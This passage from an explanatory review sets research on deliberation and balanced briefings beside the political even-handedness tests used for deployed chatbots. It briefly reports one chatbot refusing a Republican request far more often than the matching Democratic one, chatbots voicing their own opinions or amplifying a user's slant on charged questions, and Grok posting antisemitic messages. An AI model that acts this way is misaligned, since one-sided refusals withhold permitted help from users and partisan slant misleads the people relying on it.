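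Even the result on revenue sharing has a weakness as evidence about briefings. On the questionnaire's two factual questions about the subject, the share of correct answers rose from 27 to 34 per cent among participants who had only the booklet, compared with a rise from 24 to 64 per cent among those who had discussed revenue sharing. Two questions make a rough test, but it looks as if many people had not read the booklet or had taken in little of it. If so, the result would show that sending people a briefing changes few minds, but would leave open whether reading one does. Chatbot users are probably more likely to read what they receive, because they have asked a question.

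### Guided thinking without company

In neither experiment did anyone make a person work through the arguments alone. Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, added that condition. In 2017 they recruited constituents of two US senators, Mike Crapo of Idaho and Thom Tillis of North Carolina, to consider immigration reform. The senators did not take part, but participants knew that they would receive a report on the results. The researchers assigned people at random to three conditions and analyzed answers from 402 of them:

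- In public deliberation (198 people), groups of two to nine held a moderated text chat for up to an hour. They watched short videos, considered the pros and cons of three approaches to reform, and said whether they could accept each one's drawbacks.
- In individual deliberation (102 people), each person went through the same videos and trade-offs alone, in an online questionnaire with delays that stopped people from clicking straight through.
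- In the control condition (102 people), participants had access to all the same material but could skip it.

Afterward everyone answered 41 questions, which the researchers sorted into nine categories and scored from 0 to 1. Compared with optional information, individual deliberation raised scores by an average of 3.3 percentage points and public deliberation by 5.8. The difference between the two is unlikely to be due to chance.

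The largest gains from public deliberation were in satisfaction with the session (10 points, against 4 for individual deliberation), the feeling of having changed one's mind (9 against 5) and enthusiasm when thinking about immigration (9 against 3). The gain in factual knowledge was larger for people working alone (7 points) than for those in groups (4), though that difference may well be due to chance. The two conditions did not differ clearly on trust in government, people's sense of political influence, anxiety or anger.

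None of the nine categories measured participants' positions on immigration. To find out whether their minds had changed, people were asked if they had learned something, become less confused, come to respect the other side or revised their views. Someone can feel changed by a conversation and still give the same answers about immigration as before. So although public deliberation had almost double the overall effect, the experiment can't show that talking moves average opinion twice as far as thinking alone, or in which direction either moves it.

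The conditions may also have ended up with different kinds of people. People in the public condition had to turn up at a fixed time, while the others could fill in a survey when it suited them, and 32 people who joined a discussion never completed the questionnaire. Minozzi and colleagues weighted the groups to match on traits such as age, education and interest in politics, but they could not adjust for other traits that might make someone more likely to keep an appointment to discuss immigration with strangers.

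This doubt barely affects the comparison between individual deliberation and optional information, which is more useful for chatbots. Both groups could see the same material, and those who had to work through the trade-offs in the questionnaire gained more from it. A chatbot could prompt people to do the same. Later experiments have directly tested whether a chatbot's conversation adds anything to a static text.

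### Change before the formal discussion

Goodin and Niemeyer's *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003) found that members of a citizens' jury changed their attitudes more while taking in information than during the formal discussion. A citizens' jury is a small panel that hears witnesses over several days and then tries to reach a collective view. This one had twelve jurors and met for four days in January 2000 to consider the Bloomfield Track, a controversial road through protected rainforest in Far North Queensland (Niemeyer, *Deliberation in the wilderness*). The jurors filled in questionnaires at the start, after the witnesses had given evidence, and at the end.

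Goodin and Niemeyer explain this with what they call deliberation within. They argue that much of deliberation is a debate people hold in their own heads. Goodin had argued earlier that someone can do this by making absent people "imaginatively present" and considering how the question looks to them. Talking to others may help to start the process but isn't essential to it. If they are right, a chatbot could prompt the same internal debate by presenting several sides of a question and explaining other people's reasons well.

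Twelve jurors with no control group are weak evidence for such a broad claim. *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation* (Thompson, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) reports on three juries in Scotland that considered the principles for deciding about wind farms. One met near an existing wind farm, one near a planned site and one in a place with neither. In all three, jurors' opinions changed most during the information phase, though the size and direction of the changes differed between juries.

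*Means, Motive, and Opportunity in Becoming Informed About Politics* (Esterling, Neblo and Lazer, 2011) used a much larger sample and looked at learning rather than opinion. In 2006, twelve members of the US House of Representatives held online sessions on immigration with small groups of their constituents. Each session included 35 minutes with the member and 25 minutes of chat among the constituents. Of the 2,222 people in the study, 437 were sent background reading and then took part in a session, 528 had only the reading, and the rest had neither. A week later, the researchers asked six factual questions. They estimated that the reading alone had raised knowledge by 0.25 standard deviations, and the reading and session together by 0.61.

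The extra learning doesn't seem to have come from the sessions. Participants whose session brought up more of the correct answers did no better on the test. But session participants as a group were 9 percentage points more likely than people who had only the reading to say they had talked about illegal immigration with somebody outside the study. The researchers infer that the prospect or experience of meeting a member of Congress made people pay more attention to the subject elsewhere.

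Minozzi and colleagues cite this study as finding that the preparatory period mattered most. The study supports only the broader claim that people learned outside the sessions, which could mean the days before or the week after. Esterling, Neblo and Lazer checked whether people who expected a session read the background material more closely. They found no solid evidence that this added to what people learned, though they admit their measures of effort were poor.

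### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement disappears when knowledge and opinions are considered separately. People learned from material without discussion in Tanzania, in the congressional study and in the guided questionnaire, so briefings do inform those who take them in. The findings conflict on what changes opinions. The Tanzanian experiment and the revenue-sharing result suggest that the event does, while the results from the juries suggest that the stage before formal discussion does.

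The order of events probably explains part of why discussion changes fewer minds than the evidence does. Juries always hear the evidence first, so anyone ready to be persuaded by a good argument will tend to have changed their mind before the formal discussion opens. If a jury talked first and heard witnesses afterward, the discussion might have the larger effect. New Haven is the only one of these studies that varied any order, and it varied the order of the topics, not whether evidence or discussion came first.

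Alternatively, people may think harder about a briefing when they expect to discuss it, as the research on accuracy and accountability would predict. The Queensland jurors knew they would soon have to argue about the road with eleven other people. But the New Haven participants waiting to discuss revenue sharing also expected a discussion, and this had not changed their views. Expecting a discussion may make people think about a road they already care about without making them read about municipal tax.

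Landemore and Mercier's *Talking it out with others vs. deliberation within* also makes a theoretical case for the discussion itself, answering Goodin and Niemeyer with the argumentative theory of reasoning. According to this theory, people are naturally biased reasoners who readily produce arguments for their own side, but the bias does little harm as long as someone else is there to argue back. Someone alone with a briefing has no such opponent, which would explain the Danes' lopsided learning at home.

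The most important difference may be how the researchers defined information. In Tanzania it was a video, and in New Haven a booklet, and both deliberative polls counted questions to experts as part of the deliberation. In a citizens' jury, Thompson and colleagues point out, the information phase includes questioning the witnesses and talking informally with other jurors. Any effect of questioning experts therefore counts as an effect of deliberation in the polls but of information in the jury.

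Most of these results would fit together if people change their minds when they can question experts. Opinions did not change after the video or, on revenue sharing, after the booklet. They did change during the information phase of the juries and during the sessions in New Haven and Dar es Salaam, all of which included experts who answered questions. Only the airport result fits poorly, and people there had been hearing arguments for a year. This explanation is a guess, because none of the experiments separated the effect of the experts from that of the small groups, and Farrar and colleagues say they could not tell the two apart. If it is right, it matters a lot for the comparison with chatbots. A chatbot that prints a balanced summary is like the Tanzanian video, which informed people without changing average opinion, while one that answers the user's own questions and objections is more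 like the witnesses in Queensland.

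## Experiments in which people read both sides alone

The balanced video in Tanzania barely changed average opinions. It may have changed few minds, or it may have pushed supporters and opponents further apart by equal amounts. A famous experiment on the death penalty led many researchers to expect this kind of polarization, but later experiments suggest it is rare.

### Mixed evidence on the death penalty

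In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published an experiment with 48 Stanford undergraduates, half of them firm supporters of the death penalty and half firm opponents. Each student read about two studies the researchers had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. Students first saw a card with a study's result and rated how far it had changed their views, on a scale from −8 to 8. Then they read about its method and what critics had said, rated how convincing it was, and rated the change in their views again.

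Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, later repeated this experiment as part of a larger one. The table gives some of the original results from the appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*

| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How convincing was the study that found deterrence? | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing was the study that found none? | −1.8 | 0.1 |
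| Reported change in support for the death penalty after both | 1.5 | −1.7 |

Lord and colleagues called the pattern in the first two rows biased assimilation, meaning that people accept evidence that supports their views and find fault with equally good evidence that contradicts them. The last row was more worrying, because both groups said the same mixed evidence had made them surer of what they already thought. If balanced evidence usually does this, a fair briefing will make disagreements worse.

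After seeing only the result cards, though, both groups had reported moving toward each study's finding. The study that found deterrence moved supporters by 1.3 and opponents by 0.4, and the other study moved them by −0.7 and −0.9 respectively. The groups diverged only after reading the details and the criticisms. Perhaps the criticisms gave students reasons to dismiss the study they disliked. If so, the caveats that make a briefing more honest may also make it easier to read selectively.

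The students were also judging how much their own views had changed, and someone who has just criticized a study may feel surer without having moved. *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (Miller, McHoskey and colleagues, 1993) found that people's ratings of essays were strongly biased and correlated with how much they said their attitudes had changed. Guess and Coppock say that replications comparing opinions before and after have found no polarization. That may be slightly too strong, since *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) reported that some people do move from a moderate view to a more extreme one after reading mixed evidence, though not often.

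### Arguments from real interest groups

Taber and Lodge, the political scientists who studied directional reasoning, suspected that psychologists had missed polarization because their materials were too bland. For *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), Taber and Lodge took arguments about gun control and affirmative action from organizations such as the National Rifle Association and the NAACP, a civil rights group. They ran two experiments with 262 students in total. In one task, students chose eight of 16 arguments to read, knowing which organization each came from. In the other, everyone rated the same eight arguments, four on each side. The researchers asked students to be even-handed and told them they would have to explain the controversy to others.

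Students with strong views, and those who knew most about politics, rated their own side's arguments as stronger. They also took 25 to 50 per cent longer to read the other side's arguments. When Taber and Lodge asked some of the students to list their thoughts, most of what they wrote about those opposing arguments was critical. When students could choose what to read, the most knowledgeable third picked sources on their own side 70 to 75 per cent of the time.

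To test for polarization, Taber and Lodge measured attitudes on a scale from 0 to 1 before and after each task and fitted a line:

later attitude = a + b × earlier attitude

If b is above 1, differences between people have grown. For the most knowledgeable third of students, b was 1.27 after they rated the affirmative action arguments, so two students who began 0.40 apart would have ended about 0.51 apart. Students with weak views mostly showed no such change.

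In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2019) accepts the evidence of biased ratings but not of polarization. In the first task, students mostly chose to read their own side's arguments, so they might have grown further apart simply because each was persuaded by what they read. This is a good objection, but it doesn't apply to the second task, where everyone read the same arguments and Taber and Lodge still found polarization. Coppock also objects that neither task had a control group, so nobody knows whether answering the same questions twice, or just thinking about guns for a while, would have had the same effect.

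### Looking for backlash with a comparison group

Guess and Coppock looked for backlash, also known as the backfire effect, in which evidence for one side pushes its opponents further from that side. There was reason to doubt that it was common. The best-known example came from experiments in which the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler corrected false claims in news articles, including claims about Iraqi weapons. When Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter ran 36 versions of these experiments on a range of issues, only one produced a backfire.

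In one of Guess and Coppock's own experiments, 683 online participants with clear views on the death penalty read two studies adapted from the 1979 materials. The researchers randomly varied whether each study found that the death penalty reduced crime, found that it increased crime, or was inconclusive. Like the Stanford students, the 118 people who got one study on each side rated the study that supported their view as better and said their views had hardened.

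The comparison between groups produced a different result. On a seven-point scale of belief that the death penalty reduces crime, people who read two favorable studies ended about one point above people who read two unfavorable ones. The difference was almost the same for supporters and opponents. On support for the death penalty itself, the difference was about 0.7 points among supporters and only 0.2 among opponents. Opponents' policy views hardly moved, but the small difference was in the direction of the evidence they read.

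Another experiment showed 1,170 people two videos about the minimum wage: both in favor of raising it, both against, or one of each. A small comparison group watched videos about dull legal requirements. In a third experiment, on gun control, a national sample of 2,122 people saw either invented evidence for one side or no evidence. Most of the effects were tiny. Across all three experiments, 23 of the 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence.

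Most of those estimates concern one-sided material. The groups that got one item from each side are more relevant to balanced briefings. The next table shows how much their final answers differed from those of the comparison groups, adjusted for people's earlier views and other traits. A plus sign means a higher wage, more support or more belief.

| Balanced pair compared with | Outcome | Opponents | Supporters |
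|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral videos | Preferred minimum wage | +$0.60 | +$0.49 |
| Neutral videos | Support for raising it (1–7) | −0.34 | −0.07 |
| Two inconclusive studies | Support for the death penalty (1–7) | +0.06 | +0.19 |
| Two inconclusive studies | Belief that it reduces crime (1–7) | +0.30 | +0.28 |

In every row, the two sides moved in the same direction. The effects on the preferred wage are statistically significant for both groups, as is the effect on opponents' belief that the death penalty reduces crime. Mixed evidence made these opponents slightly more inclined to believe the other side's main factual claim. The 1979 experiment seemed to show the opposite.

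The results also show that giving people one item for each side can shift the average answer. People who watched a video on each side named a higher minimum wage than people who watched neither. Guess and Coppock warn that wage figures mentioned in some of the videos may have acted as anchors, pulling people's answers toward them, which would explain why support for raising the wage did not also increase. If they are right, a number mentioned in passing can move readers of an otherwise balanced text.

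The experiments can't rule out backlash in some individuals, because an average can hide it. One result makes backlash slightly more plausible. When the two opposing minimum-wage videos both had older presenters, opinions ended up significantly more spread out than in the comparison group. Some viewers may have reacted against a video, or some may have moved much further than others in the same direction.

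### How biased ratings and persuasion fit together

People can scoff at a study and still move toward its conclusion. Coppock argues that the two reactions naturally go together, because judging a source is different from learning from it.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the death penalty deters murder. She assumes that half of all studies are good, that a good study gets the right answer 90 per cent of the time, and that a bad one is no better than a coin toss. A study of unknown quality will then report deterrence with probability 0.7 if deterrence is real (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) and 0.3 if it isn't. When she reads a study that reports deterrence, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives:

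(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.37

Her belief in deterrence rises from 20 to 37 per cent. By the same rule, the chance that the study is a good one falls from 50 to 34 per cent, since a surprising result is more likely to come from a bad study. If it had reported no deterrence, she would have put that chance at 60 per cent. She therefore rates a study that contradicts her view much lower than one that supports it, but it still moves her belief towards deterrence. If she reads one study of each kind, their effects cancel and she returns to 20 per cent. A reader who starts at 80 per cent will show the opposite bias in her ratings and also finish where she started.

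This would explain how ratings can be biased without any polarization, and how a balanced video can leave opinions unchanged. It doesn't prove that people reason this way, since, as Coppock points out, Bayes' rule can produce almost any pattern, including backlash, if a reader's assumptions are strange enough. But the explanation does make hostile ratings poor evidence that a text has failed to persuade. When partisans rate a briefing as unfair to their side, their ratings may partly reflect what they believed beforehand.

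### Moving in parallel

Coppock concludes from many such experiments that people on opposite sides tend to move in the same direction by similar amounts. In one, people read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul in favor of a flat income tax. Democrats and Republicans started more than a point apart on a seven-point scale, and both moved toward the flat tax by between half a point and a full point. Effects are usually smaller, typically about five percentage points, and only a third to a half of the effect remains after ten days.

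In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), the political scientist Diana Mutz pointed out that if everyone moves by the same amount in the same direction, the two sides never converge. In Dallas, they often did. These experiments suggest that someone who reads balanced text alone is likely to learn something and perhaps move a little, but not to end up much closer to the other party.

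Another participant, John Sides, objected that experimenters make people read things they would otherwise ignore, and that outside experiments the parties have moved apart on many issues. Andrew Little replied that this needn't contradict Coppock, since partisans may be responding in the same way to different information. Sides also asked how much of politics consists of arguments without a party label. Rand and Tappin partly answer this in *Have We Become Too Partisan to Be Swayed?*, which describes their research in which partisans treated their party's position and the arguments as separate pieces of evidence and gave weight to both.

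Hostility seems to matter more than the label. In *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, Kim (2025) ran two experiments, with 6,020 American participants in total, that gave people information for or against the Affordable Care Act. Normally Democrats and Republicans updated in the same direction and often ended up disagreeing less. When Kim first stirred up animosity toward the other party, or put insults in the message, people became more dismissive of information that went against their views and the parties ended further apart. Kim's result may help explain why Taber and Lodge found polarization with material written by interest groups, though their experiment didn't vary the tone. The result also complicates the advice to present each side in its own words, because partisans are often rude about the other side.

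Giving people more evidence does not reliably reduce biased reading. Bækgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2019) tested 954 Danish politicians and found that their prior attitudes biased how they interpreted information. The bias grew when the researchers gave them more information.

### When opposing arguments cancel

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes one consideration stand out. For example, a rally by an extremist group can be presented as a matter of free speech or as a risk of violence. Early experiments usually gave people a single frame and found that it easily shifted their opinions. In 2004 the political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault tested what happens when people hear opposing frames together. Each frame alone pulled people toward its side, but people who heard both were more likely to choose the position that matched their underlying values.

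That result is encouraging for balanced briefings, but if liberals and conservatives each get better at seeing which policy fits their principles, the partisan gap may widen even though no one has been misled.

Dennis Chong and James Druckman showed in 2007 that opposing frames do not always cancel out. For two issues, a rally of this kind and limits on urban growth, they tested frames in advance to find a strong and a weak one for each side. The strong frames for urban growth were the protection of open space and the economic cost of restrictions. When people read two opposing strong frames, the effects largely offset each other. When they read a strong frame against a weak one, their opinions moved toward the strong frame's side, and repeating the weak one did little to change that. Sometimes a weak frame moved people away from the side it supported.

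Counting the arguments on each side is therefore a poor test of balance. A drafter could list three points for and three against, choose weak ones for the side he dislikes, and sway readers as much as if he had left that side out. But "strong" here means persuasive to the people in the advance tests, not necessarily sound. An argument can be strong because it plays on a fear, and a committee vetting a briefing has to decide whether fairness requires including such an argument.

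### A page for every voter

Oregon has tried giving voters balanced text in real elections. In its Citizens' Initiative Review, a panel of about two dozen randomly selected voters spends several days questioning campaigners and experts about a ballot measure. The panel then writes a one-page statement of its main factual findings and the best arguments for and against the measure. The state prints the statement in the pamphlet it mails to voters, who read it without having taken part in the panel's deliberation.

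The communication scholar John Gastil has studied the effect on those readers with several colleagues. In 2020 he and Kristinn Már reported survey experiments on a range of ballot measures. Reading the statements made voters' factual beliefs more accurate, and partisans learned even facts that were awkward for their own side. This agrees with Guess and Coppock's results on factual beliefs, and here the material came from real campaigns.

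The effect on votes is harder to interpret. In 2010 a panel considered a measure to lengthen mandatory sentences for some repeat offenders. In an online experiment, Gastil and colleagues found that people who read the panel's statement were much less likely to support the measure than people who did not. The statement also reported that 21 of the 24 panelists opposed the measure, whereas a briefing for a deliberative poll includes no such verdict. Readers may have been persuaded by the findings, or they may have trusted a group of ordinary voters who had spent a week on the question. Trusting the panel would be a sensible way to vote, but it is not an effect of reading both sides.

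### False balance

On some questions, giving two sides equal space misinforms people, which is usually called false balance. In 2013 Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke gave people news articles about the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. People who read an article presenting both sides were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, and more likely to think that experts were divided, than people who read one presenting only the evidence against a link.

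One remedy is to tell readers where most experts stand. The psychologist Derek Koehler tested how well this works in experiments published in 2016. He showed everyone the number of economists on each side of several questions, and he also showed some people a comment from one economist on each side. Those who read the comments saw less difference between the questions on which economists nearly all agreed and the questions on which they were split. A disagreement between two people seems to make a more vivid impression than a count.

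Megan Imundo and David Rapp had more success in 2022 with what journalists call a weight-of-evidence statement, a sentence identifying the view that most experts hold and the evidence supports. In their experiments on climate change, articles with false balance lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement, and weight-of-evidence statements helped counteract this. Together with Koehler's results, this suggests that such statements are worth including but can't be relied on to undo the effect of giving both sides equal space. It is safer not to stage a debate on a settled factual question.

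### Which questions have two sides

That advice needs a way of telling which questions are settled. Philosophers of education have argued about this for decades, because teachers have to decide when to present several views impartially and when to teach one of them as correct. They have discussed three main tests:

- On the behavioral criterion, a question is controversial if large numbers of people disagree about it.
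- On the political criterion, it is controversial if the shared values of a liberal democracy, such as equal rights, don't settle it.
- On the epistemic criterion, it is controversial if people can hold opposing views on it without being unreasonable.

Michael Hand defended the epistemic criterion in 2008, building on earlier work by Robert Dearden. He argues that the purpose of education is to teach people to think and act rationally. A teacher who presents a question as open when the arguments on one side are decisive gives students a false picture of what reason supports. The behavioral criterion fails for this reason, since it would make vaccine safety controversial as soon as enough people doubted it. Hand also applies the test to moral questions. He argues that schools should teach that there is nothing wrong with homosexuality, because the arguments against it fail, however many people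 accept them.

Critics doubt that the criterion can be relied on so heavily. Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith (2014) argue that teachers should use it flexibly, and that a teacher can share a conclusion and the reasons for it while still inviting students to disagree. Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy focus more on whether a question is being debated in legislatures, courts and elections, and point out that questions can move between open and settled over time. People who disagree about a policy also often disagree about whether the other side is being reasonable, so asking a committed opponent of abortion to apply the epistemic criterion to abortion will mostly yield that person's opinion of abortion.

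The organizers of deliberative polls mix these tests. In their 2021 briefing, they opened climate policy to debate but not the cause of warming, which fits the epistemic criterion. Taking the proposals from elite debate is closer to Hess and McAvoy's test. This division works when facts and policies can be kept apart. It works less well for questions such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. Such questions are partly factual, but experts disagree on them, and the answers largely determine which policy looks sensible.

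## How even-handedness is defined and checked in deployed chatbots

A company that runs a chatbot has to decide which political questions to treat as open, just as teachers do. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, has adopted something close to the epistemic criterion. In its constitution, which describes the character and behavior it wants Claude to have, Anthropic asks for reticence mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude is supposed to say so, even if the answer is unwelcome. Claude has to judge which questions are open during each conversation, whereas the committee for a deliberative poll would settle this in advance.

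Companies and researchers use words like "even-handedness", "objectivity" and "neutrality" for at least four ways of being fair about a question once it counts as open, illustrated here with a carbon tax.

| Practice | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| Paired-prompt symmetry | It writes an equally good essay for a user who wants the case for the tax and for a user who wants the case against it. |
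| Within-answer balance | It gives the arguments for and against the tax in the same answer. |
| Declining to give an opinion | It won't say whether it favors the tax, though it may explain the debate. |
| Arguing one side on request | It writes the essay in favor when a user asks for one, whether or not it mentions the case against. |

A chatbot can be even-handed in some ways and not in others. For example, one that never gives an opinion on a proposed tax can still favor it through what it mentions.

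### What the companies want

In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic asks Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and to make the best case for most viewpoints if asked. It also wants Claude to pass the "Ideological Turing Test" by describing each side's views in a way that side would recognize and support. Organizers of deliberative polls aim for much the same standard when they ask opposing sides to approve a briefing.

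The company pursues these aims partly through character training, rewarding the model for answers that fit a list of written traits. In one published trait, Claude disavows rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views", but a good essay for a carbon tax will alter some readers' views, and the trait doesn't define how much is undue. In another, Claude's role is to inform people and not to challenge their existing beliefs, whereas deliberative polls do challenge them. A chatbot that took this trait literally might wait for the user to ask about the other side, and the Danes who read up on the euro at home mostly didn't look for it. Anthropic describes the traits as experimental and revises them regularly. It also applies its standards only to its own apps, so a business building a product on Claude can configure it to reflect the business's own views.

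OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes its goal as objectivity. Under the 2025 version of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, the models were to describe significant views fairly and give each attention in proportion to its support. This is a sensible guard against false balance, but it makes the result depend on whose support counts. If most voters like a policy and most economists dislike it, the case for it could take up most of an answer or very little of it.

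*LLM Civic Discourse*, a primer on how language models handle politics, cites reporting that Google's Gemini has been far more reticent than its rivals about political figures and elections. xAI instead emphasizes truth-seeking. In July 2025, its published instructions for the chatbot Grok included a line about not shying away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The company removed the line after Grok posted antisemitic messages.

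### Anthropic's test with paired prompts

Anthropic checks for symmetry by sending a model requests from opposite sides and comparing the answers. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts, one for each combination of 150 political topics and nine types of task, such as writing a persuasive essay, evaluating evidence or telling a funny story. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* illustrates the method with one request to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare and another to argue that it weakens healthcare.

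The model answers each prompt separately, without seeing the other. A second language model, the grader, then reads both answers and judges them on three measures:

- Even-handedness is whether both answers are helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- Opposing perspectives is whether an answer acknowledges the other side, for instance through caveats or a direct account of its arguments.
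- Refusals is whether the model declines the request.

If Claude wrote two thorough essays on the Affordable Care Act and neither mentioned any of the other's arguments, the pair would score well on even-handedness and refusals but badly on opposing perspectives.

Anthropic published its first results from the automated version of this test in November 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest even-handedness score, at 97 per cent, and GPT-5 scored 89. The company gave figures on all three measures for four other models.

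| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Scores for Claude have since risen a little. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gave 95 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 96 for Sonnet 4.6. That September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reported 98.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9 for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent. These figures come from the model without its system prompt, the standing instructions that the Claude app adds to every conversation, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2025 scores. The improvement came from requests for humorous stories with a political point and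 requests to convince the user of a position, so it is little evidence of how Claude explains a policy to somebody who just wants to understand it.

Later that month, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5.5 as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5 in the new model's *System Card* (2026). In October, Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99 per cent for its 5.5 models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) from The Stochastic Parrot, a site run by AI. The site tried 36 mirrored pairs of its own on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and graders from two other developers passed 34 to 36 of each model's pairs. These results are consistent with a high score, but the test was too small to confirm 99 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna did worse on one pair, declining the Republican version in 7 of 10 attempts and the Democratic version in 1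 of 10.

### Who judges the answers

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the November 2025 results, including its own. To check for bias in the grading, Anthropic had other models grade some of the same answers, and GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only said that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. Sonnet 4.5 failed such pairs, and was also stricter when one side's essay was clearer or more persuasive. This stricter standard seems better, because otherwise a chatbot could look even-handed by being vague.

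Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85 per cent of the time. Anthropic correctly presents this as a sign that models are more consistent than people, but some of the human disagreement may have come from people with different politics having different ideas of what is fair. A committee vetting a briefing is supposed to bring out those differences. Agreement between two language models doesn't show that both a Democrat and a Republican would accept an answer. Models also can't really administer the Ideological Turing Test, because passing it depends on how people who hold the view react.

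The test also rewards similar strength of evidence on both sides. This is reasonable on many topics, but where the research mostly favors one side, a model can make the evidence look equally strong only by exaggerating the weaker case or holding back on the stronger one. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* cites research in which models that focus on factual accuracy appear politically biased when the facts lean one way. A perfect score across 150 topics might therefore be a bad sign, depending on the topics. Anthropic's constitution warns against false balance, but the company's headline measure can't easily distinguish it from genuine balance.

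### How symmetric answers can leave out the other side

Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot to make the case for a carbon tax, another 100 ask for the case against, and the chatbot gives them all excellent essays that leave out the opposing arguments. The chatbot would score 100 per cent for even-handedness, yet each person would have read only the side they asked for and may well come away more confident. The score would be the same if 180 people had asked for the case in favor and 20 for the case against, although the chatbot would have written nine times as many essays for the tax as against it.

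The 2025 results show that this happens in practice. About 65 per cent of Sonnet 4.5's answers did not acknowledge the other side, but only 6 per cent of its pairs failed on even-handedness. Even if every answer in the failed pairs was one-sided, at least 59 per cent of all its answers were one-sided and belonged to a pair that passed.

A one-sided answer is not necessarily a fault. Many of the prompts ask for a story with a point of view or a persuasive essay, which a student preparing for one side of a debate has good reason to want. A one-sided answer to an analytical question is harder to defend. Some prompts in the test ask what research supports a position, and someone who asks that may want to know whether the position is right. The published averages combine all nine types of task, so they don't show how often Claude mentions contrary research in such cases. By September 2026, Anthropic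 was reporting that Fable 5.1 was more likely to acknowledge opposing perspectives in the Claude app than any other recent Claude model.

In the South Korean poll on nuclear reactors, every participant got both sides' chapters. If the organizers had instead given each participant only the chapter they asked for, the poll would still have passed a test of paired-prompt symmetry. A high score on such a test is good evidence that a chatbot will help Democrats and Republicans equally well, but weak evidence that it gives anyone a balanced briefing.

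### OpenAI's test

OpenAI judges each answer by itself. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions that the company wrote, five on each of 100 topics. The five range from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, for example, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged liberal question asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one says the country is being invaded and asks why it doesn't use the military.

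In OpenAI's test, a grader model checks each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political slant, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another when the user has not asked for a one-sided answer, and refusing without a good reason. It then scores the answer from 0 to 1, where 0 is free of bias. Because the test checks for balance within each answer, it would catch some one-sided answers that Anthropic's even-handedness measure misses.

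Of the models tested, o3 had the worst score, 0.138, and GPT-4o scored 0.107. OpenAI says the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30 per cent. The scale is strict enough that even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score 0. Models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones, where they tended to give their own opinions, cover one side more fully or escalate the user's language.

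Charged liberal questions biased the models' answers more than charged conservative ones did. This could mean the models lean left, or that the liberal questions were more provocative, since the two sets weren't exact counterparts. Anthropic's paired prompts control for this difference better. Another limitation of the charged-question test is that its grader, GPT-5 thinking, was also one of the models with the best results.

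OpenAI applied the same method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT answers have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers would be higher. If one answer in twenty were political, fewer than 0.2 per cent of political answers would show bias, which is still low. But the company's prompt test left out web search, which a chatbot depends on for news about a current election.

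### How people use chatbots for politics

Survey estimates of the share of US adults who have used AI for election information include 8 per cent (Pew Research) and 40 per cent (the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center), depending on how the question is asked, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. Erikson's *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (2026) reports that nearly 5 per cent of voters had already used a chatbot to help decide how to vote before the United Kingdom's local elections in May 2026. One in ten Dutch citizens had planned to do so in their parliamentary election the previous October.

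Records of actual conversations suggest that people mostly want information. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75 per cent of US conversations in the Claude app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 per cent were about elections or voting. Only about 0.01 per cent asked whom or what to vote for. That is at most 25 conversations in this sample, so the estimate is rough.

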